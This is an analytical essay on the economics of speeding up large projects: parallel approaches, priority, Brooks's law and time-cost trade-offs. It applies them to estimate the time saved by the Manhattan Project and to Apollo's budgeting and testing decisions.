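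A company will pay to shorten a project only if it expects to earn the money back. A government can also count benefits that never reach the company, such as lives saved or a shorter war, so it may reasonably accept losses that would ruin a private firm. Scherer similarly argues that when society gains more from an invention than its inventor can collect, the best number of parallel attempts for society is larger than the most profitable number.

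Combining the two methods gets expensive quickly. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought parallel paths made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply relative to the whole system. Building a factory for every approach violates the last condition. Five $200 million factories for five independent drugs, each with a 30 percent chance of success, cost $1 billion, and there is a 17 percent chance that none of them will be useful. The builders of the atomic bomb did something like this with their rival ways of making bomb material.

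### Priority, and the trouble with extra people

Priority claims put one project's orders ahead of everyone else's. They cost the treasury little, because the burden falls on other customers, who wait longer. They save only the time an order would have spent in a queue. If a machine tool takes two months to make but would normally arrive 12 months after it is ordered, top priority can save at most ten months.

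Priority works best when few projects have it. A factory that makes ten tools a month and has 100 orders can ship a single urgent order almost at once. If officials mark 60 of the 100 as urgent, the last urgent order takes six months. The officials must then rank the urgent orders, and a vital project may still have to wait behind others.

Skilled people are harder to add quickly than tools because they have to learn the job. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this rule, now known as Brooks's law, an outrageous oversimplification. Training newcomers takes experienced staff away from their work. The number of pairs who may need to coordinate also grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2, where *n* is the number of people, so a team of five has 10 pairs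 and a team of 50 has 1,225.

In an example from Brooks, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months remain, so the manager adds two people to try to finish on time. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only the other two make progress. By the end of the month, seven person-months of work remain, and the five people have one month left. Brooks adds that redividing the work and testing it for longer will take still more effort, and concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had been added.

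His conclusion depends on the extra work of dividing the task and testing, for which he gives no figure. Three people working alone would finish after five months. If training were the only added work, the enlarged team would finish after about 4.4 months, which is still late but sooner than the three alone. The extra division and testing would have to take three person-months, a quarter of the original job, to cancel the time saved by adding people.

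McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, also disputes how much time is lost to training new staff. He doubts that three people could do so much in two months that explaining it would take a whole month. He accepts that new staff do harm near the end of a project, but thinks most managers are much further from the end than they believe. He also asks what "later" is measured against. If the original schedule was hopelessly optimistic, a project that adds staff and still misses its date may have finished sooner than it would have without them.

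Data on programmers suggest that larger teams get more done, even though each member produces less. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 open-source projects on GitHub with more than 100,000 developers between them. After adjusting for how much developers edited one another's code, they found that a team twice as large produced 22 to 30 percent less per member. The larger team would therefore still produce 1.4 to 1.56 times as much in total. If all that output were useful and the work could be divided freely, doubling the team would shorten the job by roughly 29 to 36 percent.

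*Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the main analysis on ten projects with four different software tools, and productivity again fell as team size grew. Other researchers disagree. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes one study in which the output of open-source projects grew faster than the number of contributors, though the effect weakened above ten people. Gote and colleagues argue that poor project selection and other mistakes in handling the data can produce such results. Gote and colleagues compare teams of different sizes and do not follow late projects as they hire, so their figures are better evidence about the effect of team size than about Brooks's law.

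How fast a team can grow may matter as much as how large it gets. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30 percent a year, according to Brooks's notes to his book, in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*. At that rate, a team takes over two and a half years to double. F. J. Corbató of MIT added that long projects should expect to lose 20 percent of their people each year, so a team of 100 that grows to 130 in a year has to absorb about 50 newcomers. These are two experienced managers' judgments about software, but they suggest why a well-funded program could still be short of capable staff in its first years.

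### Decisions under one authority

A single director who controls the budget can save the time a project spends waiting for permission. If ten decisions on the critical path each take a committee a month, and a director can make each in three days, the project gains nine months without anyone working faster. The risk is that the director is wrong and no one else has the power to object. One person's judgment also tends to shape all the approaches a program funds, which makes them more likely to fail together.

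A project can also speed up decisions by letting small teams make them. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (Brooks, 1995), a former head of IBM's software business reports that quality, productivity and morale all improved after the company gave small teams control of their own schedules and methods. A Microsoft manager reports a similar experience with teams of 30 to 40 people. Both were describing their own reforms and gave no measurements, and team members told Brooks that their bosses had given up somewhat less control than the bosses thought. Still, a director who insists on approving every technical choice can easily create new delays as teams wait for approval. It makes more sense to reserve the director's time for disputes between teams and for decisions to stop funding an approach, which no team is likely to make about its own work.

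Central control also tempts people to gather scattered teams in one place. Brooks had seen perhaps half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another, and none succeeded. The new team started over each time, even when it had good documentation, advanced designs and some of the original staff. He blamed the loss of a team that had learned to work together.

### What each month costs

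Put together, these methods give a time-cost trade-off, a curve of how much a project costs at each possible duration. Scherer's 1966 paper derives one from uncertainty alone. In one of his cases a research problem has 60 possible solutions. Each costs $1,000 and one period to try and has a 5 percent chance of working, so that trying all 60 gives a 95 percent chance of success. A manager can try them all at once or spread them out and stop at the first success. His formula for equal batches gives these costs:

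| Periods allowed | Expected cost | Added cost of removing the last period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $24,900 | |
| 4 | $26,700 | $1,800 |
| 3 | $29,700 | $3,100 |
| 2 | $36,400 | $6,700 |
| 1 | $60,000 | $23,600 |

Shortening a project from two periods to one costs 13 times as much as shortening it from five to four. A manager in a hurry pays for dozens of attempts that an early success would have made unnecessary. Haste also costs more when the required chance of success is higher. Running all the attempts at once costs 1.4 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods for a 50 percent chance of success, about three times as much for 95 percent, and 4.3 times as much for 99 percent.

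Unlike a crash program, the cheapest plan holds back most of the attempts in the hope that they won't be needed. Scherer calculated that, to finish within six periods at the lowest cost, a manager should try six solutions in the first period and increase the number each period, reaching 17 in the last. This saves about 3 percent compared with equal batches.

Measuring the curve for real projects is much harder, because nobody runs the same project twice at different speeds. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) used managers' estimates for 29 product innovations to study how sharply costs rose as the schedule shortened and how far companies overlapped project stages. They also calculated the most profitable duration for each innovation and compared it with the actual one. Because the managers were estimating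 results at speeds they had not tried, the curves are informed guesses about an unobserved *T*₀.

In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), David Teece estimated how cost varied with development time for 20 projects in which companies built factories abroad with American technology. He found that faster schedules cost more, especially when the project was large or nobody had yet used the technology commercially. Crash programs are usually large and rely on new technology, so each month they save is probably among the most expensive to save. However, 20 factory projects are limited evidence about the cost of speeding up work on an atomic bomb or a Moon landing.

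Software has the strongest evidence for a numerical limit on how far a project can be shortened. In 2019, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer drew attention in Communications of the ACM to McConnell's survey of published studies and cost models. The studies and models differ on how much extra money a given saving in time takes, but in all of them a well-run project can finish at most 25 percent sooner than its normal schedule, a speedup of 1.33. The normal schedule is itself an estimate, and some of the agreement comes from models, so the limit is less certain than Meyer implies by calling it a "theorem." It is consistent, though, with Brooks's rule of thumb that planning takes a third of a software schedule, writing code a sixth and testing half. If extra programmers could write the code instantly but speed up nothing else, the project would finish only 17 percent sooner.

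In the early 1960s General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, told Scherer that the quickest way to develop a weapon was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks Schriever had overhead in mind, since a slow project has to keep paying for its staff and buildings while it waits. A drifting project can often save its first months at no extra cost, even if further cuts to its schedule would cost more. Comparing a crash program with a drifting one will therefore overstate how much time the crash program's money saved.

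How much to spend on finishing a project sooner depends on what the time saved is worth. Scherer's rule is to keep shortening the project until saving another month would cost more than a month of the finished product's benefits is worth. Under this rule, Nelson's imaginary Air Force, which valued a month at $1 million, should build three prototypes. If it were at war and valued a month at $4 million, it should build four, though doing so would still save less than three months.

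## The Manhattan Project: how much time was saved

Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first atomic explosion, and the American government spent almost nothing on a bomb during the first half of that time. In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows. American scientists pursued two materials that could sustain a reaction fast enough to explode, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium is easier to extract, but a nuclear reactor must first make it from ordinary uranium.

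| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn discovers fission in Germany |
| October 1939 | The American Uranium Committee meets for the first time |
| July 1941 | British scientists complete the MAUD report on a uranium bomb |
| December 1941 | American officials adopt a policy of all-out effort |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge |
| December 1942 | The first reactor runs in Chicago, and Roosevelt approves full-scale plants |
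| November 1943 | An experimental reactor starts up in Tennessee |
| July 1944 | The Los Alamos bomb laboratory gives up on a plutonium gun |
| February 1945 | Los Alamos settles the design of the implosion bomb |
| July 16, 1945 | The Trinity test succeeds in New Mexico |

### The slow start

The Uranium Committee, led by Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, argued at its first meeting over $2,000 for graphite. Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences* that an Army officer told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Eugene Wigner replied that if so, the Army's budget should be reexamined, and the officer told him he could have his $2,000. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the committee's report mentioned a bomb as a possibility and requested four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Gosling records that the $6,000 Fermi was waiting for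 came in February 1940.

In June 1940 Briggs gathered a group of scientists to advise the committee, but told them at their first meeting that they would not meet again. Several of them were not American citizens of long standing, and he feared a congressional investigation if the money produced nothing. Szilard says this halted the uranium work for six months. In November Columbia University received a contract for $40,000.

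A British calculation changed official minds. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that a bomb using fast neutrons might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. An earlier published estimate for uranium had been in tons. According to Ord, American physicists did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them about it. The MAUD committee, set up by the British government to study the idea, reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered.

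According to the Nuclear Museum, a National Academy of Sciences committee then checked the British result and agreed by early December that a bomb was possible in theory. On December 18, 1941, James Conant, one of the two leading science administrators of the war, told the officials and scientists in charge of uranium research about the new policy of all-out effort.

### Szilard's lost year

Much of the evidence for Szilard's claim that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year comes from his own papers, as does some of the evidence against it.

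Szilard writes that no one in the United States ran a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Together with the six-month standstill after June 1940, this meant about 15 months of little progress. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, he listed later delays. He attributed four months to the choice of an unsuitable contractor, five to moving the experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee, and six to security rules that kept him from discussing with Edward Teller how pure the plutonium had to be. He gave no total, and adding up the figures would be a mistake because the delays may overlap and some may have affected work that was not urgent.

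The best support for his claim concerns materials. The Chicago team had a working reactor within two days of getting pure enough materials, so anything that delayed the materials delayed the reactor. Szilard believed he could have introduced a better way of making uranium metal in 1941 instead of mid-1942, but nobody had told him that another group at Columbia already had the compound it required.

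People outside government were slow too. When Szilard pressed Fermi for a crash program in July 1939, Fermi's response was "very cool," and he later turned to research on cosmic rays while waiting for money. The head of physics at Columbia saw no point in starting before the autumn. Union Carbon and Carbide refused to lend the graphite. The economist who had offered to deliver Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, dated August 2, held it until October.

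A year is therefore a plausible estimate of the total delay, but the evidence doesn't support "at least a year", and officials share the blame with scientists and industry. The government is most clearly responsible for the five months between the MAUD report and the all-out policy, though some of that time was spent checking the British figures. The United States was also still at peace in 1940 and might have been unwilling to build huge secret factories then, even if Briggs had responded promptly.

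### What was known when the money was committed

The American program spent about $15 million before September 1942 and more than 100 times as much over the next three years. These figures come from *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the official history. Hewlett and Anderson had access to classified files, though officials could ask for changes to the text.

By the time Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on December 28, 1942, the basic physics was largely understood. Fermi's team had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction 26 days earlier. Experiments with tiny samples had shown that plutonium undergoes fission much as uranium-235 does. Several methods of separating uranium isotopes worked in theory or in a laboratory.

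Engineers lacked nearly all the quantities they needed. In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would take. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten. He complained that he was like a caterer told to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

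The cost estimates were worse. The MAUD report put a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million, and Ord estimates that the American plants cost more than 40 times that. Their running cost per bomb was about 70 times the British estimate. The British had expected each bomb to need 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times as much, though less would have worked. Szilard heard that Du Pont, the chemical company Groves wanted to build the plutonium works, at first gave a production reactor a one in a hundred chance of success.

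The project's leaders also did not know that reactor-made plutonium would make their preferred bomb design unworkable, or whether the alternative could work. When they committed the money, they knew that a chain reaction was physically possible but almost nothing about what it would cost to turn one into a weapon.

### Three ways to enrich uranium

In May 1942 Conant thought five ways of producing bomb material looked equally promising, but he warned Bush that they might finish six months or a year apart. Anyone who dropped some early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously." Groves took the same view and built large plants for two methods of enriching uranium, which means increasing its share of uranium-235. One separated the atoms with magnets, and the other pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. Each plant cost about a quarter of the project's budget.

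By the spring of 1944, neither uranium enrichment plant had reached its intended enrichment, and Los Alamos was still waiting for samples. In June Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, suggested thermal diffusion, a method that the project had earlier passed over and the Navy was studying on its own. The method uses a difference in temperature and could enrich uranium only slightly, but Oppenheimer saw that slightly enriched uranium would make better feed for the other plants. Groves hired a contractor and gave it 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental unit.

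The new plant was working by early 1945. By April the engineers were running the three processes in series, from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion to electromagnetic separation. Lenfle thinks that treating the methods as stages of one process very probably saved the uranium bomb. The usual case for parallel approaches assumes that managers will pick the best one and drop the rest. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of all three plants, they could combine methods they would otherwise have dropped, because each one enriched the uranium fed into it. The thermal diffusion plant accounted for about 1 percent of the project's cost.

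The project pursued several methods but still dropped the best one, the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got it working with fairly minor changes, and it proved about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too quickly and then only tinkered with it. This was a drawback of haste, though nobody knows whether a more patient team would have had centrifuges ready by 1945.

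### Building Hanford before the tests

The project's leaders decided in November 1942 to skip the pilot stage and go straight from research to production. Du Pont then designed the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, while scientists were still doing the research the design depended on. Du Pont first planned to cool the reactors with helium, but in February 1943 it switched to a water-cooled design by Wigner, who had spent the previous year trying to get engineers assigned to the idea and had been given one engineer. The project had picked Hanford for the plentiful electric power that helium cooling needed, and by luck it also had good water.

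The Chicago scientists wanted a water-cooled pilot reactor of 10,000 or 20,000 kilowatts. They got a 1,000-kilowatt air-cooled one in Tennessee, while Du Pont began work on three production reactors of 250,000 kilowatts each.

The Tennessee reactor gives a rough idea of how much time this saved. Szilard's group learned in February 1943 that it would be built, and it started up nine months later. If a water-cooled pilot had taken as long, and Du Pont had waited for a few months of results before breaking ground, Hanford would have started about a year later than it did. A single reactor built on its own schedule is weak evidence, but no other figure in these accounts comes as close to measuring the time saved by one shortcut.

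The risk was large. In February 1944, Szilard thought the Hanford reactors had hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time. Four months before the planned start, engineers still had not settled how to seal 50,000 pieces of uranium in watertight aluminum cans. If even a small fraction of the cans had leaked, they could have put a reactor out of use. The reactors did run, and they made the plutonium for the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb. Their success does not show that the odds were good, though Szilard had a personal reason for pessimism because Du Pont had rejected his design for cooling with liquid bismuth.

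He also accused Du Pont of wasting time on safety. When the company asked the scientists for a safe distance between reactors, they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and recommended a very large distance. He wrote that they would have given a very different answer if anyone had asked them to balance safety against men, materials and time. The resulting layout needed 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railway.

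### Priority and people

Ord dates the period of major commitment from September 1942, when Groves took over and the project received a high priority rating, AA-1, for its orders. This mattered because in the months before, the Chicago laboratory had no authority to buy its own materials and relied on luck. Its director, Arthur Compton, happened to be a friend of the family that owned a chemical company, and the company purified the uranium oxide. Szilard persuaded another firm to run a few simple experiments on making the metal. A college professor turned his laboratory into a factory and soon produced two tons of metal a day.

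The rating's benefit is hard to measure in months because it applied to thousands of orders at once, and only some of them were delaying the project. Labor gives a better sense of scale. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944 and, because so many quit, perhaps 500,000 over its whole life. About two-thirds of the work was construction.

Money could not increase the supply of scientists in the same way. All the research and development, including Los Alamos, came to 8 percent of the project's cost. Radar and other war work needed the same people, and no government could train many more first-rate physicists before the war ended. The United States had an unusual number of them partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe, an advantage the project had not paid for.

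### The summer of 1944

Los Alamos planned to set off its bombs with a gun, which would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a mass large enough to explode. As a backup, Oppenheimer had a small group working from the start on implosion, in which explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium crush it inward. The gun drew on long experience with artillery, while nobody had ever produced an implosion as symmetrical as a bomb would need.

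In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from the Tennessee reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, stray neutrons from those atoms would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium came together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July further measurements had confirmed the problem. The project now had no workable design for a plutonium bomb, and because of trouble at the enrichment plants, it lacked the uranium to use in the gun design.

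Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Still hedging, he wrote to Groves on July 18, 1944, that the staff should wind down the plutonium gun work in a way that let them restart it within the next month and lose no more than a month. The laboratory probably froze the implosion design on February 28, 1945, and it tested the bomb on July 16, a year after the crisis.

The organization absorbed the surprise well because a backup already existed and one director could move most of the staff onto it. The laboratory could also call on people such as John von Neumann and George Kistiakowsky. Ord doubts that the implosion bomb would have been ready in time without them. The project was also lucky that its leaders did not foresee the problem at the outset. Ord suggests that they might have abandoned plutonium altogether if they had.

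The surprise also came later than it had to, because the experimental reactor was due to start in May 1943 but did not run until November. Had it started on schedule, Los Alamos might have learned of the problem in the autumn of 1943 and spent half a year less on a gun that could not work. A program that skips its pilot plants has fewer chances to discover such problems early.

It is uncertain how long the failure of the plutonium gun delayed the bomb, but it was surely less than the year spent on implosion, because the gun would also have had to wait for plutonium from Hanford. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, a biographer of Groves says that until early 1945 the general could not begin to see when he would have enough plutonium for a test and a weapon.

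The uranium bomb was insurance throughout against the failure of implosion. At the end of 1944, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that he no longer hoped for an implosion bomb by late spring. He expected a uranium gun bomb around August 1, 1945, without a full-scale test beforehand, and a second by the end of the year. The United States dropped the first on Hiroshima on August 6, three weeks after the Trinity test. If implosion had failed, it would still have had that bomb, but only that one, in the summer of 1945. In the end, running both routes did little to bring forward the first bomb. It mainly increased the number of bombs and protected the date against the failure of either route.

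### The planners' dates and other countries' bombs

The Manhattan Project took longer than its planners expected in 1942. Bush's March forecast of a bomb in 1944 was off by more than six months. A September 1942 directive limited the Chicago laboratory to work on reactors that could yield useful amounts of plutonium by the spring of 1944. Groves later described an early construction schedule as "wholly unrealistic" because the research was not advanced enough to begin even a general design. These dates already assumed a crash effort, so they cannot be used to measure how much time that effort saved.

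Four other countries built bombs over the next two decades, and their schedules can be compared with the Manhattan Project's. The decision dates below are the conventional ones.

| Country | Decision | First test | Time taken | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | December 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 7 months | |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | 5 months |
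| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | 2 years 2 months |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months | 1 year 7 months |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | 6 years 2 months |

The times in the table are less exact than they look because they depend on when each program is said to have started. If the American program is dated from Groves's appointment, every lead grows by nine months. The Soviet program had been running on a small scale since 1943, and counting from then, it took about six years. France did not formally order a test until April 1958, and counting from then, it took a year and nine months less than the American time in the table.

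Espionage shortened the Soviet time. According to Ord, estimates of the gain usually range from one to two years. Adding that back raises the American lead from five months to roughly one and a half to two and a half years. This adjustment may be too large, because the two-year figure rests mainly on Soviet scientists learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, and part of that benefit came before the table's start date.

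All four countries also knew that a bomb was possible. Before Hiroshima, any government that funded one risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. On August 12, 1945, the United States published Smyth's official account, which described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. A country starting after that could avoid many of the dead ends the Americans had explored. It therefore needed less time than an unhurried United States would have needed starting in 1941, so the comparison understates the time the Americans saved.

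Differences in resources bias the comparison the other way. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after an invasion and was so short of uranium that captured German stocks brought its first large plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but had a much smaller economy than the United States. China was far poorer than any of the others, and its ten years reflect that poverty more than the value of American haste. A rich country working at a normal pace would have taken less time than most of these programs did.

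Nobody has a sound way to quantify the last two corrections, one of which would raise the estimate and the other lower it. The British and Soviet comparisons, the most useful of the four, put the American lead at roughly one and a half to two and a half years.

### A range for the saving

The time saved depends on what the project is compared with. Suppose American officials had still decided on a bomb in December 1941 and funded it well, but had tested pilot plants before building full-sized ones and tried fewer methods at once. Waiting for a pilot plant at Hanford would have added about a year. The comparison with Britain and the Soviet Union suggests that the crash methods saved about two years, though the uncertainty is wide in both directions. One to three years is a defensible estimate, which would mean the crash methods made the project 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it would otherwise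 have been.

There might also have been no wartime commitment at all, and Wellerstein finds it easy to imagine no American program. Lenfle thinks that managers with more time would have done the basic research first and that the bomb would have come years later. If the government had made the decision between 1946 and 1950, and the work had then taken four to six years, the first test would have come between 1950 and 1956. The wartime program would then have saved roughly five to eleven years, but these dates are guesses about politics. Britain might have gone ahead sooner with Canadian help, or the Cold War might have forced an earlier decision. But without the war, Congress might have refused for longer.

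No one can defend a narrow range for this second case. An estimate that the Manhattan Project saved a decade is mostly a guess about when a peacetime government would have agreed to spend $2 billion on an unproven weapon.

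## Apollo: what Kennedy's deadline changed

When Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 for a Moon landing, NASA already had a plan for one, but it was slower and no president had agreed to pay for it. NASA's long-range plan under President Eisenhower (NASA 1959) set the target date for a crewed flight to the Moon as "Beyond 1970." In April 1961 NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, narrowed this to after 1970 but before 1975 in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) had given Eisenhower a later estimate for a landing, about 1975, at a further cost of $26 billion to $38 billion.

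Eisenhower thought Apollo was far too expensive. The historian John Logsdon writes in *Project Apollo* that Eisenhower left it out of his last budget and that Kennedy declined to put it back in March 1961. The Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit on April 12, and within days Kennedy asked his advisers for a space project that the United States could win.

### What NASA already had

Several parts of a Moon program existed by then. NASA had inherited the F-1, an engine with 1.5 million pounds of thrust, from the Air Force. A team under the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was building the first Saturn rocket, which got the same thrust from eight smaller engines. Project Mercury, NASA's first crewed program, launched an astronaut on May 5. None of the rockets planned at the time could land a crew on the Moon and bring it home, but in February a NASA working group under George Low had concluded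 that such a mission needed no invention or breakthrough. The group thought a landing was possible between 1968 and 1971, for $7 billion.

Kennedy's advisers chose the Moon partly because the Soviet Union's bigger rockets would give it much less of an advantage there. Dryden saw no chance of beating the Soviets to a space station, but von Braun pointed out that a Moon landing would require ten times the performance of existing Soviet rockets. The government set its deadline only after engineers had said it was feasible, so Apollo is a poor guide to what happens when a government sets a date for something nobody knows how to do.

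### Money and people

NASA's budget grew fivefold after the speech, rising 89 percent in the first year, 101 percent in the second and another 38 percent as it approached its peak of $5.25 billion in fiscal year 1965. Between 1961 and the end of 1965, NASA's staff doubled to 34,300, and its contractors' workforce on NASA projects rose from 57,000 to 376,700. In 1962 Kennedy gave Apollo the government's top priority rating, DX.

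According to Dryden's notes, most NASA projects ran on a single shift with some overtime because the agency had set its schedules by the money and facilities available. He thought more of both would speed up a number of projects. Others were at an early stage of design, when people need to exchange ideas, and adding shifts would have helped them little.

He estimated that NASA would spend $22.3 billion over ten years on the slower plan and $33.7 billion if it aimed to land in 1967. The $11.4 billion difference overstates the added cost of the faster plan, because the ten years ended in 1970, before some of the slower plan's largest bills came due.

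### Choosing a route

Funding alone could not settle which spacecraft NASA should build. The agency first planned to send one large craft straight to the lunar surface and back, which required a giant rocket called Nova with eight F-1 engines. A second option was to launch the pieces on two or three smaller rockets and join them in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued for a third option, lunar orbit rendezvous. The crew would leave their return ship in lunar orbit, go down in a small lander and then rejoin the ship. Because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home stayed in lunar orbit, the spacecraft weighed much less in total, and one Saturn V, with five F-1 engines, could launch it.

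Houbolt bypassed his superiors twice in 1961 to make this case. NASA's managers at first wanted to discipline him, but the Houston center responsible for the spacecraft agreed with him in early 1962. Von Braun followed in June because he thought that separating the lander from the ship that reentered the Earth's atmosphere would greatly simplify both. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected strongly, and the argument lasted until November. According to one account, Kennedy ended it by telling NASA's administrator, James Webb, that Webb ran the agency and should decide.

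Lunar orbit rendezvous spared NASA from developing the Nova rocket, which probably saved years, though none of the participants put a figure on it. Some of that time was lost because NASA took 18 months to choose the method. It hired a company to build the main spacecraft in November 1961 but could not hire one for the lander until November 1962, and the lander was the last part to be ready.

### The price of six months

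Brainerd Holmes, who ran the crewed program, kept asking for about $400 million more through the summer and autumn of 1962. Webb refused to request it from Congress or to take it from NASA's science programs. Holmes then told Kennedy directly that more money could bring a landing sooner, and Kennedy asked Webb whether a 1966 landing was possible. Webb's reply of October 29 (NASA, 1962) gave costs for different landing dates. The budget director, David Bell, added a slower option in his *Memorandum for the President* of November 13.

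| Target for the landing | Change in spending | Change in date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1966 | $900 million more in 1963, $800 million more in 1964, and 10 to 15 percent more in 1965–1967 | 12 months sooner |
| Mid-1967 | $427 million more in 1963 | 6 months sooner |
| Late 1967 | None (NASA's plan) | |
| Late 1968 | $900 million less in 1964 | 12 months later |

Bell expected the landing program to cost $7.8 billion from 1965 to 1967 under NASA's plan, so a 10 to 15 percent increase would be about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. Gaining a full year would therefore cost $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion. Costs usually rise as a schedule shrinks, and here the rise would be steep, with the second six months costing about five times as much as the first.

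Moving the target from late 1967 to mid-1967, the first six months of speedup, may have been even cheaper than it looked. By Bell's figures, the program would cost $15.1 billion from 1963 to 1967 with either target, because the faster plan would spend less in 1965 and 1966. NASA would have spent most of the $427 million anyway, but later. The money would have paid for more work on the rockets, earlier purchases of Apollo hardware, and an earlier rendezvous flight in Gemini, the two-person program that followed Mercury.

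Webb described the plan to land in late 1967 as vigorous but not a crash program, a term he reserved for the option of landing in 1966. He rated the chance of meeting any target set so far ahead as no better than even, but he thought the odds of landing within the decade were excellent.

Kennedy called the rivals to the White House on November 21 and secretly taped the discussion. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, prepared by the space historian Dwayne Day, Kennedy asked Webb whether $440 million would save six months. Webb doubted it would save much time. He said NASA could draw up a schedule showing a gain of four to six months, but he thought big programs seldom ran that way and the money would mainly insure against delay. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, warned that a crash program that ran into trouble could take longer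 to sort out than a better-paced one. Holmes disagreed, saying, "We're money-limited right now on things we should be doing."

Dryden cited Mercury as evidence. NASA had scheduled 18 to 24 months for the Mercury mission, which took 39. A structural problem in the Atlas rocket had delayed it by six to eight months, and NASA had to blow up another rocket after its guidance failed. NASA had not allowed for either problem in its schedules, and could not have foreseen them with a larger budget.

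Webb also worried about what contractors would do with the money. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn V when NASA wanted about 3,900. McDonnell wanted to spend $25 million a month on Gemini, and Webb had allowed $16 million. Both companies had spare engineers and an incentive to call the work urgent.

Webb also had political reasons for caution. To gain the six months, NASA would have had to start spending at once, before Congress voted, and Kennedy would have had to declare this necessary for national security. If Congress then refused, NASA would have had to undo commitments all over the country. Webb's doubts about the engineering may have been sincere, but he also did not want to ask Congress for more money, and the doubts gave him a reason not to.

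Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union and told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space," but he left without deciding on the supplement. In December he asked Wiesner to look again. Wiesner answered in January 1963 that about $100 million, if it came very soon, could have an important effect on the schedule by ensuring that the Saturn V was ready. In the end Kennedy provided no supplement and ordered no acceleration, and Holmes resigned in June.

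Congress then made the program slower than Webb had planned. He had said that a late 1967 landing needed $6.2 billion for NASA in fiscal year 1964, and Congress gave the agency $5.1 billion. Under Bell's slowest option, NASA would have received $5.0 billion to $5.3 billion that year and aimed for late 1968. Bell also warned that targets could slip by as much as a year, in this case to late 1969. This comparison uses only one year's budget, and Bell could not have foreseen what went wrong later, but Apollo as it happened looks more like his slowest option than like the plan Kennedy had approved.

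### Flying every stage at once

George Mueller, who replaced Holmes in September 1963, asked two experienced engineers for a private review. They told him that the first landing attempt would probably come in late 1971 and that NASA was unlikely to meet the deadline at acceptable risk.

Mueller's main remedy was all-up testing. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told NASA's centers on October 31 to fly all the stages live from the first launch, with a complete spacecraft on top. Von Braun's team had always tested rockets one stage at a time, starting with a working first stage under dummy upper stages, but the Air Force had already used all-up testing for its Minuteman missile. With all-up testing, an early failure would destroy much more hardware, and engineers would learn nothing about the upper stages.

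Von Braun's staff were incredulous but could not find a good argument against testing all the stages live. Von Braun recalls in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that dummy stages filled with water would have been much shorter than the real ones, so the test rocket would not have behaved like the final one. Filling them with liquid hydrogen would have solved this, but then the engineers might as well burn it. The first Saturn V flew successfully on November 9, 1967, and the third carried a crew.

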